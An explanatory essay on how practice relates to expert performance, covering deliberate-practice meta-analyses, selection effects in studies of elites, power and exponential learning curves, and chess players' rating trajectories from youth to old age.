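The evidence on reliability does not clearly favour either side. In one study, chess players' estimates of their current weekly study correlated at 0.60 with their diaries, and the figure for the Berlin violinists was 0.74. Memories of practice from fifteen years earlier are presumably worse, which supports Ericsson and Harwell's lower figure for reliability. But the correction accounts only for random errors. If successful people tend to exaggerate how hard they worked, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction will raise it further. For games, music and sport, practice seems to account for between 30 and 60 per cent of the real differences in performance.

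The reanalysis also tested whether a teacher makes practice more effective. The correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice guided by a coach or teacher and 0.51 for solitary practice without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*, an article in *Current Psychology*, argues that individual tailoring is the most important feature of deliberate practice and that the pooled studies mostly failed to measure it. That may be true, but Ericsson and Harwell's own figures do not establish an advantage for guided practice, and 14 effect sizes are too few to detect a modest one.

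### Elite athletes and the return to practice

A second meta-analysis, Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick's *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (2016), covered only sport. Practice explained about a fifth of the variance in performance across athletes of all levels, but 1 per cent among elite athletes (those who competed at national level or above).

It would be easy to conclude that practice stops working at the top, but the figure does not show this. The two music schools described earlier had equal gains for every hour of practice. An example with diminishing gains is closer to most real skills. Suppose that every doubling of practice adds 100 points to a player's rating, and that everything else about the players spreads their ratings with a standard deviation of 200 points. Measure practice in doublings, so that a player with 8,000 hours is one doubling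 ahead of a player with 4,000. If s is the standard deviation of practice measured in this way, then

variance explained = (100s)² / ((100s)² + 200²)

In a broad group of players, s might be 1. If the median player has practised for 4,000 hours, the typical range is 2,000 to 8,000 hours. Practice explains 10,000/50,000, or 20 per cent, of the variance.

In an elite group nearly everyone has practised a great deal, so s might be only 0.3. If the median is 10,000 hours, the typical range is about 8,100 to 12,300. Practice then explains 900/40,900, or about 2 per cent, of the variance. But an elite player who doubles their practice still gains 100 points, the same as a weaker player.

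Practice would explain a somewhat larger share, 8 per cent, if elite players also differed less in talent and other respects, with a standard deviation of 100 points instead of 200. But we could still infer little from that share about how much players gain from practice. A result of 1 per cent is possible whether elite athletes improve with every season of training or no longer improve at all.

As in the formula from Buenos Aires, the gain per hour shrinks. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours adds the same 100 points as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many hours. The player never reaches a limit but may feel stuck for years. The pooled studies cannot show whether real skills follow this pattern. Some researchers converted hours to logarithms before computing the correlation and others did not, but Macnamara and colleagues found no significant difference between the results.

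The Berlin pianists show the same effect in real data. When Ericsson's team analysed twelve experts and twelve amateurs together, the correlation between practice and performance was the second highest of the 157. A later paper used essentially the same data but analysed experts and amateurs separately, on a task easy enough for the amateurs. The experts' correlation ranked 155th and the amateurs' 130th. Ericsson and Harwell cite this restriction of range to explain the weak result among elite athletes. Hambrick and colleagues accept that it must have contributed, but reply that Ericsson claimed in 1993 that practice is closely related to performance even among the elite.

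Restriction of range calls for the same caution about talent as about practice, and it weakens one of Ericsson's own arguments. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the *Journal of Expertise*, notes that he and others inferred from the weak correlation between cognitive ability and skill that ability plays no role in becoming an expert. Critics answered that studies of experts exclude much of the general population, and therefore most of the variation in ability.

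Total hours of practice are an especially poor measure for people with decades of experience. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study that compared young expert pianists with older experts aged 52 to 68. The older experts had practised alone for 57,739 hours on average and the young ones for 17,927, but the older group performed no better. Older pianists who kept up 10 to 15 hours of practice a week did match the young ones. Practice over the last ten years predicted performance better than practice over a whole career.

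Ericsson and Harwell explain this as maintenance practice, which preserves a level of skill instead of raising it. The additional 40,000 hours may also have offset the effects of ageing. Some of the tests had to suit amateurs, so they may have missed any deeper understanding of music that the older pianists had gained. Still, this comparison addresses the effect of decades of practice more directly than any of the pooled percentages, and it shows no sign of continuing improvement in the skills tested.

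### The best juniors and the best adults

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) examined whether the people who excel early are the ones who eventually get furthest. Their review in *Science*, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players. Hambrick and Macnamara were co-authors.

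Their most widely quoted finding is that outstanding juniors and outstanding adults are nearly 90 per cent different people. In sport, 82 per cent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72 per cent of international adults had not done so as juniors. To combine the two figures, Güllich and colleagues divided the number of people who belonged to both groups by the number who belonged to at least one. If p is the share of juniors who succeeded as adults and r is the share of successful adults who had succeeded as juniors, then

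overlap = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1)

With p at 0.18 and r at 0.28, the overlap is about one in eight. This measure is strict, since two groups of equal size that share half their members would count as 67 per cent different.

In chess, comparing the world's top ten under 14 with the adult top ten also gives a turnover of nearly 90 per cent. Much of this was inevitable, because 77 children appeared in the under-14 top ten from 2001 to 2006, but only 26 adults appeared in the world top ten in the nine years from April 2015. Even if all 26 had once been on the junior list, 51 of the children would have missed out.

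More surprisingly, chess players who had ranked in the world's top three were rated 62 Elo points lower at age 14 than players who had ranked fourth to tenth, though they peaked 48 points higher. A 62-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 59 per cent. However, the comparison involves only 15 players in the higher group and nine in the lower. Two late developers among the 15, each 465 points behind the others at 14, would be enough to produce the whole 62-point gap.

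There is much more evidence from sport. Compared with athletes who reached only national level, world-class adults had started their main sport later, practised it less and progressed more slowly at first. They had practised other sports more, on average two of them over nine years of childhood and adolescence. The difference in practice of other sports was about half a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete would have practised other sports more than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64% of the time. Among juniors the pattern was reversed, and the best had specialised early.

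Güllich and colleagues found similar patterns elsewhere. Nobel laureates had worked in more fields than winners of national awards, and the most successful operas tended to come from composers with experience in many genres rather than those who had written many operas of the same kind.

### Could selection produce these patterns?

Critics soon objected that the review compared only people who had already succeeded. *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates the objection with basketball. Short players do well in the NBA, the top American league, even though being short is no advantage, because they have to be exceptional in other ways to get in. Height therefore looks much less important in the NBA than it is among everyone who plays. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard, who argues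 that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that restricting the sample to the elite reverses the relationship.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Imagine 1,000 young athletes, of whom 100 are junior stars. Ten of the stars (10%) and 18 of the other 900 (2%) become world-class adults, so stars are five times as likely to reach the top. Another 60 stars and 42 of the others reach national level but go no further. Among athletes who reach at least national level, then, 10 of the 70 stars (14%) are world-class, compared with 18 of the 60 others (30%).

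A researcher who studied only these adult elites would find that those with more early success reached a lower final level, even though early success had improved everyone's chances. By Güllich and colleagues' measure, the 100 junior stars and the 28 world-class adults are also more than 90 per cent different people.

The reversal in this example depends on how athletes reach national level. Junior stars get there easily, perhaps because squads give places to teenagers with good results, while late developers tend to reach either the very top or nowhere near it. If selection depended only on adult performance, and early and adult performance followed the usual bell curves, selection would weaken the relationship between them but not reverse it. A negative relationship may therefore reflect real differences in how athletes reach each level, but it does not show that early success or heavy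 specialisation holds anyone back.

Güllich and colleagues considered whether their results were a statistical artefact. They rejected restriction of range and regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones, arguing that neither would produce a negative relationship. This reply does not address the kind of selection in the example. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that tests the problem with simulations and real careers in chess and athletics, finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of a predictor. The result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite.

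Güllich and colleagues also report that athletes who reach international junior championships have about 49 times the odds of reaching senior ones, compared with all other young athletes in their sports. Most senior internationals still come from those other athletes, because they make up more than 99 per cent of the total. Few other signs of promise are likely to raise the odds 49-fold, so the researchers' claim that top early performance is not a sensible criterion for choosing whom to train is hard to accept in full. A better conclusion would be that academies should leave room for late developers.

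Faster learning could also explain the finding about practice in the main sport, because an athlete who learns quickly needs fewer hours to reach a given standard. The finding therefore does not show that the national-class athletes would have done better with less training.

The review's most useful finding about plateaus is that many people who improve slowly end up higher than others who improve quickly and level off. The speed of early learning is therefore an unreliable guide to the level people eventually reach. Güllich and colleagues offer three possible reasons why broad early practice might help. Two of them are that people who try several fields may find one that suits them better, or may avoid injury and burnout. Neither requires them to learn anything useful for their final field.

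The remaining possibility is that varied practice makes people better learners, because they learn to recognise patterns across fields and find out which methods of learning suit them. If so, an expert who has levelled off after years of narrow practice might improve more in their own speciality by practising in a new field than by spending another thousand hours in the old one. The athletes and scientists in these datasets chose their own paths, so the evidence cannot separate this explanation from the other two.

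## Learning curves from cigar makers to young chess players

If slow starters sometimes overtake fast ones, the early years alone cannot show how far someone will get. Psychologists have therefore looked for a formula for the whole learning curve, which plots a person's performance against practice. A correct formula would also let them predict performance after more practice than anyone has yet had.

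The most famous data come from a cigar factory, where the British psychologist Edward Crossman collected the working speeds of ten women who operated cigar-making machines in the 1950s. The women who had made more cigars worked faster. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019) recount in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman* that the time per cigar was still falling very slightly among women who had made more than ten million, so they had not reached a final limit, if there was one.

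Crossman compared different women, so some of the trend may be due to slow workers leaving the factory early. Speed is also a narrow measure of skill. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who practises a slow movement for years is not trying to play it faster.

Crossman found that one formula fitted the cigar makers and several other tasks, including card sorting, adding digits and operating a lathe:

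time per task = a × (number of times done)^(−b) + c

This is the power law of practice. The constant c is the time that practice cannot remove, such as the time the machine itself needs. If c is zero and b is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time. Later researchers found the same pattern in reading distorted text and in the career of the writer Isaac Asimov. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, his first 100 books took nearly 20 years and his fourth 100 a little under four. He became about five times as fast, though this does not show that the later books were better.

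The first well-known learning curves had been less smooth. In the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter of Indiana University tested trainee telegraph operators week after week. The students got steadily faster at sending Morse code, but at receiving it they improved, stayed at the same speed for weeks, and then improved again. Bryan and Harter thought the students had learned to hear letters first, then words, then phrases, and had plateaued while the lower-level habits became automatic. Later studies of Morse trainees often found no plateau, and in 1958 the psychologist Fred Keller called it a phantom.

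### Exponential and power curves

Two formulas have dominated the debate. For a chess rating after T years of tournament play, they are:

exponential: rating = A − B·exp(−C·T)

power: rating = A − B·T^(−C)

In both functions, A is the asymptote. B is the player's distance from it, measured at year 0 in the exponential and at year 1 in the power function. C determines how quickly the player covers that distance. *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the exponential with A = 1830, B = 790 and C = 0.18, and the power function with A = 2200, B = 1000 and C = 0.3. Both imaginary players start near 1200 and approach 1800 after twenty years.

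The yearly gain shrinks on both curves, but they differ in the relative learning rate, the share of the remaining distance to the asymptote that the player covers in a year. On the exponential curve, this rate is the same every year, about 16 per cent with these numbers. On the power curve, it falls from 19 per cent between the first and second years to 11 per cent in the following year, and to only 3 per cent between the tenth and eleventh. The rate at any moment is C for the exponential function and C/T for the power function.

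The exponential player therefore halves the remaining distance about every four years and has almost nothing left to gain after thirty. The power-law player halves it between years 1 and 10, again by year 100, and again by year 1,000. Both formulas have an asymptote in this version, but only the exponential player gets close to it in a human lifetime.

### Why each new pattern helps less

In the early 1980s Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that the power law comes from chunking. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) applies the theory to a laboratory task with ten lights and ten buttons. Some of the lights come on, and the person presses the matching buttons as fast as possible. There are 1,023 combinations with at least one light on. In an earlier experiment by Robert Seibel, performance on this task followed a power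 law for more than 75,000 trials.

A beginner deals with each light separately. According to the theory, people store patterns that they meet as chunks, build larger chunks out of smaller ones, and need less time for a chunk than for its parts. They acquire new chunks at a constant average rate, so they learn as many in the thousandth hour as in the first. However, large patterns recur less often than small ones. A particular light is on in about half of the trials and a particular pair in about a quarter, but a chunk for a particular setting of all ten lights, which saves more time per use, applies only once in 1,023 trials.

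A simplified calculation shows how this leads to a power law. Suppose a task has M elements and the learner knows all the useful patterns of up to s elements. The learner then needs M/s steps to do the task. Suppose also that knowing all those patterns takes k·s^p chunks, where p measures how quickly patterns multiply as they get larger. A learner who gains c chunks per trial has cN of them after N trials, so

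cN = k·s^p, which gives s = (cN/k)^(1/p)

steps per trial = M/s = M·(k/c)^(1/p) · N^(−1/p)

This is a power law with exponent 1/p. If p is 3, the learner needs eight times as many chunks to double the size of the patterns, and therefore eight times as much practice to halve the number of steps. Halving it again takes another eightfold increase.

With the lights, patterns multiply even faster, because each additional light doubles the number of combinations. By the same calculation, the number of steps then falls only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of practice. Over a limited range, this can be hard to tell from a power law, and the curve from Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation of 72,633 trials looked like one.

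Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation was not fully independent of the human data. The full program ran on only nine trials with five lights, so they used a simpler model to simulate longer practice. If this model had learned a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered all 1,023 combinations in under four passes. They slowed it down by having it learn at only 1 per cent of opportunities.

The simulation also shows that power-law improvement can't continue forever in a finite task. A trial took 13 units of time plus 31 for each pattern, so five lights took 168 units as separate patterns and 44 as a single chunk. A learner who has a chunk for every combination cannot get below 44. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to learn every pattern, though a player may run out of useful ones to learn.

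Chunking theory can predict an exponential learning curve instead of a power law. Gaschler and colleagues explain that this happens if the opportunities for chunking run down, because someone who has already chunked most of the patterns has fewer left to combine. To get a power law, Newell and Rosenbloom had to assume that people learn all the smaller patterns before any larger ones, and that practising a large pattern also strengthens its parts. The choice of formula therefore depends partly on how much there is to learn. A learner who masters a constant share of what remains of a fixed stock each year will follow an exponential curve, but improvement can continue for much longer if there are always larger patterns to learn.

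Crossman thought instead that workers improve by trial and error, trying slightly different methods and keeping the faster ones. As they get better, a random change is less likely to help. In the simplest version, where every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of methods, the chance that the nth attempt beats all the earlier ones is 1/n, so improvements become very rare but never stop. Someone who makes 2,000 attempts can expect about eight improvements, counting the first attempt, and will need about 3,400 more attempts for the next one.

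Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a search of this kind 2,000 times, with 2,000 attempts in each run. A power function and an exponential fitted the decline in improvements about equally well, each explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. Even a perfect description of someone's learning curve may therefore not show why their progress is slowing.

### The problem with averages

In 2000 the psychologists Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the power law was largely an artefact of averaging. If two pupils both start 1,000 points below their limits, and one covers half of the remaining distance each year while the other covers a tenth, both follow exponential curves. After a year they are 500 and 900 points short, so their average distance has fallen by 30 per cent, to 700. It falls by 24 per cent in the second year, 19 per cent in the third and only about 10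 per cent in the tenth, because by then the fast pupil has almost finished and the slow one accounts for nearly all of the remaining distance. The average therefore shows the falling learning rate of a power law, although neither pupil's own rate changes.

When Heathcote and colleagues fitted curves to each person separately, the exponential fitted better than the power function in 33 of 40 data sets. Later researchers repeated an old experiment in which people trace a figure while watching their hand in a mirror. The exponential fitted the 16 individuals' errors better, but the power function fitted their average better, as Heathcote and colleagues had predicted.

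This result weakens one reason for expecting improvement to continue for decades, but the exponential has problems of its own. Both formulas require gains to shrink from the beginning, and Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) note clear exceptions in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They tested versions of the formulas in which learning starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off. In most of the tasks they covered, a delayed exponential described people's response times best. But a limit on how fast people can respond in a laboratory need not apply to what they can come to understand over a career.

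### Ten years of German chess

Gaschler and colleagues tested the formulas on skills that take years to acquire. The German chess federation records almost every tournament in the country, including those in schools. The researchers selected the 1,383 players in its records for 1989 to 2007 who had entered between the ages of 6 and 20 and had played every year for at least ten years.

The exponential fitted the first five years better than the power function for 88 per cent of the players. The researchers then used only those five years to forecast each player's later ratings, which is a harder test because a flexible formula can fit past data well without capturing a real pattern. The exponential predicted later ratings more accurately for 62 per cent of the players, compared with an expected 50 per cent if the two functions were equally good.

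Neither formula forecast the youngest players' ratings well. For those who had started between 6 and 9, the exponential was typically wrong by about 198 points and the power function by 381. The errors were much smaller for players who had started at 18 to 20, and the power function did slightly better, at 75 points to the exponential's 88. The older starters also had less improvement to forecast, since they gained 270 points on average between their first and tenth years, while the youngest gained 894.

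The 88 per cent is weaker evidence for an asymptote than it seems. With the power formula, the gain from year 1 to year 2 must be at least 1.7 times the gain from year 2 to year 3, whatever the values of A, B and C. An exponential with a small C is almost a straight line, so it fits a child who gains about 100 points every year much better than a power function can, even though the child shows no sign of levelling off. Many of the players improved like this. In nearly every group that Gaschler and colleagues formed by age and year of birth, the average rating rose in a straight line or accelerated during the first few years.

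Many players improved late. Gaschler and colleagues divided the sample into thirds by how much the players had gained in their first three years, and only the top third followed the expected pattern of large early gains and smaller later ones. The bottom third lost a few points at first. They later partly caught up, but after ten years they were still behind the players who had started quickly. Early progress helped predict the level these children would reach by year ten, but it was a poor guide to the path they would take.

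One explanation for the slow start is that young children play few tournaments in their first years. This can't be the whole explanation, because the youngest starters also gained more rating points per game over time. Gaschler and colleagues suggest that children become better at learning itself. They can read more chess books, travel to stronger opponents and organise their own training. The researchers had no records of study outside tournaments, so some of the children may simply have started working harder at home.

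An S-shaped curve, with gains that first grow and then shrink, would describe such players better. Someone who enters tournaments with good teachers and study habits would start halfway up the S and show only the slowing part. This may be why international players, who are already strong when their records begin, look more regular. In data that the psychologist Robert Howard published, their average rating rose from about 2200 to over 2500. Gaschler and colleagues calculated that these players covered about 20 per cent of the remaining distance each year, with no sign that the rate was falling.

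A constant rate is evidence for the exponential, especially because averaging normally makes the rate appear to fall. But calculating the remaining distance requires assuming a final level. If researchers use the last recorded rating as that level, even a true power law can look exponential. For example, the imaginary power-law player from earlier has an asymptote of 2200 and a rating of about 1793 at year 20. If researchers treat that rating as the limit, the player seems to cover between 14 and 17 per cent of the remaining distance in every year from the fourth to the tenth.

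Ten-year records of young players also cannot show what happens at 50, when ageing has to be considered. Neither formula allows for decline, though most players with long careers eventually get worse.

### Leaps in a video game

Smooth curves may be the wrong description of how individuals improve. In *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues describe nine people who each played 248 five-minute games of Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists designed for research on skill. The average score rose steadily over the 31 sessions, much like a textbook learning curve, but no individual player improved that way. Averaging hid the plateaus, drops and jumps in the players' scores because they happened at different times.

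Gray and colleagues looked for moments when one measure of a player's game improved while another got worse, a possible sign that the player was trying a new method. Around the 71st game, one player found that destroying the fortress quickly enough stopped enemy mines from appearing. But without mines the player couldn't earn the points for destroying them, and gave up the idea. Some 70 games later, the same player worked out how to use a mine to help destroy the fortress, which saved a shot and also earned the points for the mine. The player's score fluctuated wildly while they worked on this. The researchers had programmed this version of the game themselves and had not known that the trick was possible.

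The evidence so far is only a set of examples. Gray and colleagues picked out the interesting periods by eye, and with several measures tracked over 248 games, some measures will move in opposite directions by chance. But they could also describe what the player had started doing differently, and ordinary practice of the old method does not explain the change.

Slumps can have causes other than a new method. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) analyses long practice at a simple assembly task and finds that the ups and downs in performance were more than random noise. One slump arose because the level of skill no longer matched the surroundings, as might happen when parts on a workbench are laid out for a slower way of working. Rearranging the bench could then improve performance more than another month of practice.

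People often stay on a plateau because a better method would make them worse at first. Someone who has typed with two fingers for years will be slower when they begin to learn touch-typing, and many go back to their old method. Gray and colleagues mention an expert architect who had carried over the sequence of steps from paper drawing to a computer design program. Edward Thorndike, one of the founders of the psychology of learning, thought in 1913 that most apparent limits were of this kind, and that people rarely stop improving because they have reached the limit of their abilities.

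By the 1960s, high jump records were improving only by tiny amounts. In 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic title by going over the bar backwards, and jumpers who adopted his technique went on to clear greater heights. Like the volunteer who memorised digits, the earlier jumpers had been near the limit of their method.

The same thing can happen to a computer program when its goal is too narrow. Gray and colleagues describe programs that learned to play Tetris, in which players arrange falling pieces to complete and clear horizontal lines. A program that learned to clear as many lines as possible soon levelled off at around 100,000 points. It was already close to perfect at that goal, since 506 pieces can fill at most 202 lines. A program that used the same learning method but aimed to score points reached about 200,000 because it learned to take the risk of clearing several lines at once,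 though its progress was much less smooth.

### What the curves imply after a thousand years

The two imaginary chess players from *Playing off the curve* show that a good fit is little help in predicting the distant future. The table extends their curves to a thousand years and adds a made-up third player whose curve is logarithmic, 1200 + 460·log₁₀(T), and has no asymptote.

| Years of play | Exponential | Power | Logarithm |
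|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1170 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 5 | 1509 | 1583 | 1522 |
| 10 | 1699 | 1699 | 1660 |
| 20 | 1808 | 1793 | 1798 |
| 100 | 1830 | 1949 | 2120 |
| 1,000 | 1830 | 2074 | 2580 |

After twenty years, the three players are within 15 points of each other. After a thousand years, the exponential player is still an ordinary club player, the power-law player would score about 80 per cent against the exponential player, and the third player is as strong as a grandmaster.

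More data from the second decade would hardly help to choose between the first two curves, because they never differ by more than about 21 points in that period. Even in the first five years, where Gaschler and colleagues fitted the exponential to each player's results, it typically missed the ratings by 40 to 80 points. Averaging over thousands of players would reduce the noise, but it would bring back the distortion that Heathcote and colleagues identified.

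None of the three forecasts deserves much confidence. Gaschler and colleagues chose the limits of 1830 and 2200 for an illustration, and a limit estimated from real ratings would also depend on the formula. The logarithmic curve cannot continue forever, since it would eventually pass the rating for perfect play, about 3570, but only after more than 140,000 years, so that ceiling would not limit this player in the first thousand.

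Forecasts over such periods depend mostly on whether learners keep finding better methods, and curves fitted to a single method don't account for this. In the simple version of Crossman's random search, a player who tries new methods at a steady rate can expect only about four more improvements between year 20 and year 1,000, but a player who builds new methods out of old ones might find many more. Even one improvement can make a large difference if it is as big as Fosbury's.

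## Chess careers from childhood to old age

Gaschler and colleagues followed young German players for ten years. Many tournament players compete for forty or fifty years, and their ratings and moves are on record, so researchers can use chess to study the decades that most studies of practice leave out. Over such a long period, though, the effects of practice are hard to separate from those of ageing.

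### Move quality since 1890

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, measured how well players chose their moves at different ages by comparing about 1.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish 8, a program much stronger than any human. The moves came from more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played between 1890 and 2014. The researchers left out "book moves", which players know by heart (Nautilus, *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition*, 2020).

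Performance rose steeply until the early twenties, improved slowly until about 35 and then stayed level for roughly ten years. According to Scimex's *Chess players ‘peak’ in their mid-thirties*, the decline after 45 was slight. ScienceAlert puts the start of the level stretch at 30 instead of 35. Such disagreements are hard to avoid when a curve is nearly flat, because a small change in the estimates can move its peak by several years.

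ScienceAlert counts more than 4,000 players in the sample, of whom 20 were world champions. If every game had a champion on one side, each champion contributed about 1,200 games and a typical opponent about six. Most of the evidence on how one person changes over decades therefore comes from 20 of the best players in history. A 55-year-old opponent also had to be good enough to play a champion. In LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020), Sunde acknowledges that players leave professional chess from about age 50 because they are no longer competitive, so the true decline is probably steeper than the curve shows.

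Strittmatter and colleagues also found that later generations played better at the same age and peaked earlier. The improvement was largest among players under 20 and fastest in the 1990s, when strong programs became available on home computers. Older players have also improved on their predecessors. *Computers and chess masters* tracks the best players, the best juniors and the best seniors from 1985 to 2021, and all three groups chose better moves over time.

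These improvements make it difficult to interpret the level stretch. Players' results may depend on their age, on the calendar year (because everyone learns from new books and programs) and on their year of birth (because each generation grows up differently). The three are tied together:

calendar year = year of birth + age

Suppose that players neither gain nor lose between 35 and 45, and that those born each year are one point better throughout their lives than those born the year before. The results would be identical if every player lost one point a year to age but gained one point a year from advances in the game. No amount of data on ages and dates can distinguish these two cases. Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the improvement to year of birth, as in the first case. Only bends in the curve, such as the slowdown in the early twenties, are the same in both cases.

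In a more recent study, the researchers Necati Alp Erilli and Ali Zafer Dalar make a much stronger claim about early peaks. World Chess' *Your Brain Peaks at 30. Chess Proves It* reports that they examined all 1,814 living grandmasters and put their average peak age at 30.65. Those who earned the title in the 1970s peaked at 37.6 on average, and those who earned it between 2019 and 2024 peaked at 23.1.

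Much of that difference is probably an artefact. Someone who became a grandmaster at 18 in 2021 is now about 23, so their highest rating so far can't have come at 37. As some of these players pass their current best ratings, the average peak age will rise. Young players seem to reach a high level sooner than they used to, but nobody can know yet when the newest grandmasters will peak.

### Players with hundreds of rated games

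FIDE has counted each player's rated games since July 1985, so its lists can show how long frequent competitors keep improving. Few players have played enough games to help answer this. Of the 3,471 players who joined the list between July 1985 and July 1989, most of them already masters, half had played at most 109 rated games by July 2006. Only 220 had played at least 740, and 131 of those became grandmasters.

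Another group of 327 players, which overlaps with this one, joined between 1985 and 2006 and played at least 850 games each. Their average rating rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and did not change significantly between about 700 and 900 games. Players who would reach the world's top ten levelled off at much higher ratings than the rest. Robert Howard, who compiled the lists for researchers, thinks such players have reached the limits of their natural talent.

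The level stretch is too short to support that conclusion. A logarithmic curve, which never levels off, fit the average ratings slightly better than a power curve did. A player on a logarithmic curve who gained 200 points between the 25th game and the 725th would gain only 11 more by the 875th, which is easy to miss.

The five players with the most games offer a better test. Each played between 2,355 and 2,607 rated games from July 1985 to October 2007, more than three times as many as the world champion Garry Kasparov played in roughly the same period. On the same logarithmic curve, they should have gained about 59 points between their 875th and 2,375th games. Instead, their ratings fluctuated within a range of about 100 points, with no upward trend.

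Age is an unlikely explanation for at least three of them. They were 20 to 23 when the count began and 42 to 45 when it ended. If they played at a steady pace, they had stopped improving by about 30. Their rivals' progress is also an unlikely explanation, since Regan and colleagues found that players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality from the late 1970s to the late 2000s.

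These players come the closest in the chess records to showing that experience alone stops producing gains. But there are only five of them, and nobody knows how much they studied. Someone who plays more than 100 serious games a year may have little time to work on weaknesses.

### How far ratings fall

Arpad Elo made the first estimate of how chess ratings change with age. He found that 36 elite players were on average about 120 points stronger at their peak than at 21 or 63. By his formula, a 63-year-old would expect to score about a third of the points against themselves at their peak. In 2007 the psychologists Roring and Charness objected that Elo had used too few players, and analysed FIDE's rating lists instead. They put the peak at nearly 44 and found that stronger players declined slightly less.

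In 2015 the psychologists Vaci, Gula and Bilalić reported that stronger players declined faster, but that this decline began to level out earlier, especially if they kept playing tournaments. This fitted the psychologist Dean Simonton's model of creative careers. They used the German federation's records, and Vaci and Bilalić defended that choice in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (2016). FIDE once listed only players rated 2200 or above and then lowered the threshold several times, so older players tended to enter its lists with much higher ratings than younger ones. The German records include hobby players and club championships.

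The levelling out turned out to come from the formula. Wiesend (2020), in *Researching age-related decline*, a reanalysis on the chess news site ChessBase, points out that Vaci, Gula and Bilalić had fitted a cubic curve. Without the small terms for tournament activity, the first of their two models is

rating = 597.1 + 97.3A − 2.539A² + 0.0186A³

where A is the player's age. By this formula, the average player peaks at 27 with a rating of about 1740, falls to about 1300 at 64 and then recovers to about 1655 by 80. A typical player does not gain 350 points between 64 and 80. But a cubic curve that rises and then falls must eventually rise again, and it starts to bend upwards halfway between its highest and lowest points, which here is at about 45. The players' decline seemed to stabilise because of this bend.

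The curves that Vaci, Gula and Bilalić published lack the late rise, and Wiesend could not reproduce them. He also found that 28,082 of the 40,617 German experts in their group had never reached 2000 points, the stated requirement. In a later article, *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, Wiesend (2022) recounts that the journal's editor considered his criticism valid but too difficult to follow. Experts whom the Austrian research integrity agency consulted thought the curves were wrong but saw no evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. World Chess still repeats the claim and credits ChessBase, where Wiesend had published his refutation.

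Wiesend fitted a more flexible curve, with seven powers of age, and shifted the whole curve up or down for each player. Ratings on this curve rise steeply in youth, stay nearly level for a long time and then fall at a gradually increasing rate. FIDE players, and German players who had peaked above 1500, lost about 160 points on average between their peak and the age of 75. At 75 they would expect to score about 28 per cent against themselves at their peak. This is reasonably close to Elo's result, given that his players were twelve years younger.

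Wiesend is right about the cubic curve, but his own estimate has weaknesses. He assumes that age changes everyone's rating in the same way. He also claims that playing more tournaments makes no difference in old age, based partly on FIDE players who were active at both 60 and 70. The hundred who played most, about 530 games each, lost 48 points, while the hundred who played least, about 95 games each, lost 31. Chance could explain the gap, but Wiesend included only people still rated at least 2200 at 70, so the comparison left out anyone who had played little and declined badly.

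### The players who quit

The grandmaster and economist Smerdon points out in *Chess, age and Roger Federer* that players who feel their strength fading tend to leave professional chess, which makes the effects of ageing look milder than they are.

Suppose that 100 players are all rated 2000 at age 40. If they all kept playing, half would be at 1950 by age 60 and the other half at 1750. But 40 of the second group quit playing. The average rating of the 60 who remain is 1917, so the loss appears to be 83 points, although it would have been 150 for the whole group. Following the same people over time does not solve the problem, because the steepest declines still go unrecorded.

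Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *Does Mental Productivity Decline with Age?*, followed players on FIDE's 2001 list for ten years and found that weaker players were more likely to drop out, especially among the young. By their estimates, a 20-year-old rated 2310 was about 22 percentage points less likely to drop out than one rated 2100. At 40, the difference was about 11 percentage points.

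In 2013 the same three economists used year-to-year changes in each player's results and put the peak at age 42. In *Selection and the age–productivity profile*, Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2015) put it at 21.6, after adjusting for players who had left. They observed who left among the younger generations, assumed that the older ones had lost similar players, and added those players back to the data. On this estimate, the median player improves by about 5 per cent between 15 and 21.6, and at 50 is about 10 per cent worse than at 15. Smerdon thought the results looked solid on a quick reading, but found it hard to believe that an average player is no better at 40 than at 15.

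The percentages are difficult to interpret because of how the economists measured performance in 2013:

productivity = (ratings of opponents beaten + half the ratings of opponents drawn with) / games played

A player rated 2000 averages 1,000 on this measure against opponents with the same rating, about 1,370 against opponents rated 1800, and about 530 against opponents rated 2200. A 10 per cent drop could therefore mean a loss of 35 rating points, if the opponents' ratings stay the same, or of 200, if their ratings fall along with the player's.

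Bertoni and colleagues chose this measure because they think an Elo rating measures relative ability, not productivity. In *The age-performance relationship for a cognitive-intensive task*, Kalwij and De Jaegher (2023) argue that ratings and game results should give the same age curve if players have the same incentives and are indifferent to risk. They found support for this in grandmasters' games.

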